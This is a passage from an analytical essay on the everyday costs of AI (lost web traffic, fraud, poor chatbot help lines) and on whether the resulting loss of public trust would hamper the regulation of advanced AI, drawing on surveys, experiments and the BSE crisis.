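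Richer and younger households were more likely to become users. Blank and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, 20.3% of high-income households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with 13.3% of low-income ones. The gap had grown from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points in a year. In relative terms it had narrowed slightly, because use in low-income households had grown faster from a lower base. Households headed by older people had the lowest rate, at 10.6%, compared with 24.1% for those headed by younger people. Adoption also rises with national wealth, according to Google's usage data.

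Older people may depend more on AI they didn't choose to use. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that AI overviews reduced clicks more among older users. In late 2025, 44% of US adults under 65 didn't use generative AI. These nonusers got no direct benefit from chatbots, but they could still receive AI-written scams or reach a bad chatbot when they called their bank.

The smallest websites seem to lose the most traffic. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 people who began using chatbots in their first year. Their traffic to the 500 largest sites didn't fall significantly, but traffic to millions of mostly small sites fell by 41.8%. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of a general decline and suggests that people may use the time a chatbot saves to browse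 other sites, though that wouldn't help a site whose own visitors had left.

People who write or make things can lose pride and enjoyment as well as income. In *Creative destruction* (2026), participants designed small computer games with an AI coding agent, then said what they would pay for a link to their game and to have it included on a public website. The researchers used these amounts to measure pride and enjoyment. Nobody seems to have made a similar measurement for the writers and volunteers whose sites are losing readers.

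### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. By that standard, a gain of $1 each for a thousand people fully offsets a fraud victim's loss of $1,000.

That comparison treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. If the victim earns $20,000 a year, the others earn $100,000, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, each dollar matters five times as much to the victim. The others would then have to gain more than $5,000 between them to make up for the loss. A large loss also does more damage than many small ones, because it can force someone out of their home.

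Compensating the people harmed would make the problem easier, but little of this has happened so far. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in June 2026 the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their material out of its AI search features, and gave it up to nine months to comply. This may help large publishers negotiate payment, but it does nothing for someone who has lost their savings to a scam. Governments could instead tax AI and spend the money on the people it harms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for making AI companies bear the cost of such harms, but acknowledges that some are diffuse and hard to trace or price.

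Supporters of AI can argue that its benefits clearly exceed its losses. Even the cautious estimate of the benefits of chatbots, $54 billion, is larger than the highest estimates of all the losses in the ledger combined, about $36 billion. People can stop using chatbots whenever they like, but the number of users keeps growing. Supporters can also find some support in research by the economist William Nordhaus, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. He found that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century, so most of the gains went to other people.

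The opposing argument is that the average hides losses that nobody should have to accept. The typical user values chatbots at only $11 a month, and many people don't use them at all. Victims of fraud didn't agree to take a risk so that other people could write emails faster. Some of the harm also falls on shared resources, such as volunteer-run websites, and no survey of individual users would record it.

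The case for a net benefit is strong for chatbots that people choose to use, at least on the losses measured so far, but much weaker for AI that companies choose for their customers. In the experiments, removing AI Overviews didn't make people measurably less satisfied, and Taobao's customers rated the AI lower than human staff. The value of chatbots can't justify a bad help line, because the company could bring back its staff and its customers could still use ChatGPT. Fraud is harder to separate from the benefits, since criminals can use the same tools as everyone else.

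## Whether lost trust would hinder the governing of advanced AI

Small everyday losses of time and money could do further harm if they also reduce public trust in government. Future AI systems may be able to do far more damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their developers' control. To prevent that, governments may have to issue warnings, impose burdensome rules and ask the public to rely on safety tests. People fed up with useless chatbots and AI-written junk may not go along with these measures.

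The argument has four premises:

1. People meet worse information or service than they would have without AI.
2. They blame AI for it.
3. Their trust falls as a result.
4. Governing advanced AI needs the kind of trust that fell.

All four have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 24% (0.7⁴).

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. AI has probably added to fraud losses, and Taobao's customers rated it lower than human staff, but hiding AI Overviews made no measurable difference to people's satisfaction with Google. A real decline may not be necessary, though, because people can lose trust if they merely believe things have got worse. Many believe this, including about factual accuracy, where Dolezal and colleagues found no clear decline.

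### Four kinds of trust

People can trust online information, AI products, AI companies and the public bodies that regulate them to very different degrees.

The closest long-running measure of trust in online information is trust in news. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trusted the news. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and trust fell in 29 of them, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. AI was spreading in all 48, so it can't alone explain why trust fell in some and not in others. Local politics and the conduct of news organisations presumably also matter.

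The largest survey about AI products, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The accountancy firm KPMG partly funded it. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, people had become less trusting and more worried.

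Low trust hasn't stopped people from using AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys.

Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* reports that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2025, up 10 points from 2023. Companies were adding chatbots to their help lines during those years and AI text was spreading across the web, so trust should have fallen if the second and third premises were right. The share then fell to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

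Adults under 30 account for much of that recent fall. Their trust dropped from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, so bad experiences with chatbots could be the reason. But the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%, and fear for their careers is at least as plausible a reason.

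Confidence in the government has changed in a way that has little to do with the quality of everyday services.

| Americans with little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |
| – Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| – Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% |
| – Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| – Democrats | 59% | 65% |

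The five-point rise in the first row combines a 20-point rise among Democrats with a nine-point fall among Republicans. Between the two Pew surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Supporters of both parties use the same search engines and call the same help lines, so worse service can't explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions.

### Whether people blame AI

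Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made to them. 49% viewed businesses' use of AI in advertising negatively, and 19% viewed it positively.

People are much worse at telling which content AI made. In tests described in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), they identified AI content correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the AI content was legitimate rather than fake news, they scored 44.6%, worse than guessing. People who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

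People therefore blame AI for some things that humans made and overlook some of the harm it does. For example, a victim who never suspects that a language model wrote a scam email has no reason to think worse of AI.

Suspicion can also spread to human work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not people had already suspected it. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. For written content, this penalty appears where people believe that AI produced some of the items but not others, which researchers call the "Replicant Effect". New websites are now such a mix, since Dolezal and colleagues classed roughly 35% of new websites in mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Human writers who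 can't prove that they wrote something may therefore lose readers' trust too.

Customers who reach a bad chatbot usually know it is AI, but they may blame the company that installed it. A passenger angry with an airline doesn't necessarily think less of AI in general, let alone of the officials who regulate it. The argument holds only if blame spreads that far, and none of these surveys shows that it does.

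### From suspicion to general doubt

Nobody seems to have tested whether months of bad help lines and thin web pages lower people's trust. The available experiments use shorter and stronger interventions, such as a quiz, a warning or a fake video. Several measure whether people then doubt true information too.

*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to videos showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Learning about these tools made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from genuine news.

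Psychologists separate these two effects with a measure of discrimination called *d*′:

$$d' = z(\text{share of false stories rejected}) - z(\text{share of true stories rejected})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose someone rejects 60% of false stories and 20% of true ones, and after a warning rejects 72% of false stories and 30% of true ones. Their *d*′ is about 1.1 both times, so they have become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. General suspicion does more harm than good when most of what people read is true. If 50 of the 1,000 stories this person reads are false, they now reject six more false stories and 95 more true ones.

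A much larger experiment found a small loss of trust with an unexpected benefit. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran it with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, and reported the results in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In early 2025, they randomly assigned 17,199 of the newspaper's readers to one of two picture quizzes. One group had to say which pictures AI had generated, and got 28% of the answers right. The other had to say where pictures had been taken, and got 88% right.

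The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in all six news outlets and social media platforms in the survey, by about 0.05 standard deviations each, or 0.1 for an index combining them. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell by only 0.02 points, from about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

Yet people who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days than the other group. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable but does less damage to the careful ones. Suppose a newspaper gets 95% of its stories right and a social media feed 70%, and AI lowers these figures to 93% and 55%. Readers then have good reason to trust the newspaper slightly less but read it more,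 because its lead over the feed has grown from 25 points to 38.

A respected regulator might benefit in the same way, since people who doubt what they see online need somewhere to check it. But about 94% of the experiment's participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and few regulators have such a loyal audience. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper, which would profit if the result held more widely.

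The concern about misinformation seems to have faded. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference between the groups, and a sample of that size should have detected an effect as large as the original 0.31 standard deviations. The survey would probably have missed a change of 0.05 in trust, so it can't show whether the loss of trust faded too.

Warnings can create doubt without helping people identify fakes. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake (a realistic AI-made video) of someone appearing to admit guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist made viewers less likely to consider the person guilty, but no more likely to think the video was a deepfake. The extra doubt was justified because the video was fake, but the same doubt about a genuine confession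 would be a mistake.

A specific warning that the video was fake helped viewers recognise it. But the video still influenced some people who said they believed the warning.

Politicians can exploit this kind of doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, and the support they keep by doing so is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some were then shown an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. These statements won back more support than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce overall trust in the media. Deepfakes have become far more convincing since then, so dismissing a genuine video may work better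 now.

Fakes can also damage trust in government directly. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, showed people in the US and Singapore a deepfake of a public bridge collapsing. The video raised distrust in government in the US but not in Singapore. How much trust a government loses may therefore depend on what people thought of it beforehand.

### What governing would need from the public

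Whether the lost trust matters depends on what governments would ask people to do.

| What governing may need | Whom people would have to trust | Has everyday AI harm lowered that trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in official warnings | Public bodies, and the media that carry their messages | Not shown, but experiments with AI quizzes and videos lower belief in news slightly |
| Acceptance of costly rules | Governments | Not shown; in the US, party loyalty explains recent changes better |
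| Confidence in safety tests | Whoever runs the tests | No repeated survey seems to have asked |

General doubt about online information would harm official warnings most. Suppose criminals obtain an AI system that can imitate any bank's phone line, and an agency tells people to ignore calls from their bank for two days. The warning works only if people believe that it comes from the agency and that the agency is well informed. People who have learned to suspect everything might think the warning is fake.

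The liar's dividend could also make it harder to hold an AI developer to account. A company accused of hiding a dangerous test result could call a leaked memo about it a forgery. Experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest this would work better against a memo than a video, although they tested claims by politicians, not companies.

A strict rule might delay a better medical chatbot or raise the price of a subscription, and people would see these losses but not the protection they got in return. Many might accept this whatever they think of the government, since Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans consider AI's progress too fast and only 2% too slow. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster this, and about half of adults now use chatbots that a strict rule could make worse or more expensive.

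Most people have to take safety test results on trust because hardly anyone can check whether a model would help someone make a weapon. If companies test their own models, people who distrust the companies will also distrust the results. An independent tester could avoid that problem, but only if people believed it was independent.

Some rules would need very little public cooperation. A vaccination campaign depends on millions of people turning up, whereas a licensing rule for a few developers depends on those developers obeying it and politicians keeping it in force. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for emergencies than for routine regulation.

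### Distrust as a reason to regulate

People who distrust AI companies may want stricter rules for them, so bad experiences with AI could make governing it easier. Opinion polls are consistent with this. *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows* (Weingarten, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey in which nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the 47-country study, only 43% considered current rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance.

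People can want AI regulation without trusting the government to do it well. If about 65% of Americans want more regulation and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well, at least 32% must hold both views, because the two groups add up to 132%. Someone who holds both might vote for a new AI agency and then ignore its warnings, so distrust could help pass a law and also make it harder to apply.

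These polls don't show that distrust causes the demand for rules. Fear for their jobs may lead people both to distrust companies and to want regulation.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that everyday harms can build support for AI rules. It notes that most people already favour strong regulation but rank AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When the public gives an issue such low priority, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens to it. Besides winning agreement, campaigners would therefore need to make people care more about the issue.

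Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about human extinction are a poor way to mobilise people, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. In a test of campaign messages with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

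Search data are consistent with this. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when news reports linked young people's suicides to chatbots.

Those researchers want the public to demand stronger AI rules, so they have a stake in finding a message that works. The test also measured people's responses to messages, not whether they later voted differently or wrote to a politician. Jobs and children's safety are different concerns from bad search results and help lines, so the test doesn't show that a decline in everyday information would mobilise anyone.

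Public pressure could also produce rules that do nothing about advanced AI. Parents worried about chatbots might win an age limit, for example, which wouldn't make it harder to build a weapon with AI. The age limit would help with governing advanced AI only indirectly, if a regulator set up to enforce it gained staff and expertise that it could later use on more dangerous systems.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

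If people can only worry about so much, a campaign about everyday harms could draw attention away from extreme risks. Most of the debate has been about the opposite possibility, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, which covered only existential risks for one group, only immediate harms such as bias and misinformation for another, and only benefits for the third. A fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI, usually on a scale from 1 to 10.

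People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but had a less consistent effect on their ratings of immediate harms.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the harms are | +0.36 | +0.07 |
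| How significant they would be | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it just misses statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. That experiment's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least right after people read the headlines.

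The experiments measured individual opinions, but institutions may behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extreme risks diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Even if the public cares about both extreme risks and existing harms, an agency with ten inspectors can't spend the same hours on both.

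The reverse effect matters more for the four-premise argument, but there is little evidence on it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people who become concerned about one AI risk usually become more concerned about others too. Hoes and Gilardi's data allow a direct test because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The main text of their article doesn't estimate this effect, but the data are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

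### The BSE crisis and the Food Standards Agency

In Britain, a loss of trust has already led to a stronger regulator. BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease first identified in British cattle in 1986. For years, ministers told the public that beef was safe to eat. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. But in March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human brain disease that had struck ten people. The human disease eventually killed 178 people in the UK.

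A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government hadn't lied, because it had believed the risk to people was remote. The government's mistake was a campaign of reassurance, which left the public feeling betrayed when the news came.

The Ministry of Agriculture had been responsible for both supporting farmers and protecting consumers. In 1997 the nutrition scientist Philip James recommended giving consumer protection to an independent body, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. Its board meets in public, and it has the power to publish its advice to ministers.

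The loss of trust probably helped create the agency, but it wasn't the only cause. A deadly *E. coli* outbreak in Scotland in late 1996 kept food safety in the news, and the Labour government elected in 1997 had already supported the idea.

Lost trust may also have done harm in the meantime. A 1998 paper, later retracted, suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Officials correctly said that the vaccine was safe, but the share of young children in England who received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Many of the parents whom officials were trying to reassure would have remembered being told that beef was safe, but how much BSE contributed to the fall is unknown.

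Everyday AI harm is less likely to lead to similar reform. BSE involved a single disease, a ministry with an obvious conflict of interest and a day when the official account was discredited. A few failed searches a year don't give the public a comparable event to react to. A serious fraud or a child's death might provide one, which fits the finding that stories about young people's suicides drew attention to AI regulation.

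The agency also opened late, 14 years after scientists identified BSE and four years after ministers admitted that it endangered people. It still helped everyone who bought food afterwards. A regulator for advanced AI created only after a disaster could be too late if the damage is irreversible.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, rather than to trust more overall.

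By this standard, some losses of trust are improvements. British shoppers in 1995 would have been better off trusting ministers' statements about beef less. Someone who stops believing a company's untested safety claims has also made progress. The people in *Echoes of Doubt* did not make progress, because they became more suspicious without getting better at telling true news from false.

Surveys of trust in AI can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how much people trust something, not whether it deserves trust. Suppose one safety tester misses 2% of dangerous faults, another misses 20%, and half the public trusts each of them. If trust in the first then rises to 60% and trust in the second falls to 30%, average trust drops from 50% to 45%, even though people now rely more on the better tester.

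To place trust well, people need evidence they can judge, and publishing more documents doesn't necessarily provide it. Few people could evaluate a technical report on whether an AI model can help make a weapon. More people could follow a simpler record if a testing body announced in advance which results would block a release and later reported how often it had blocked one.
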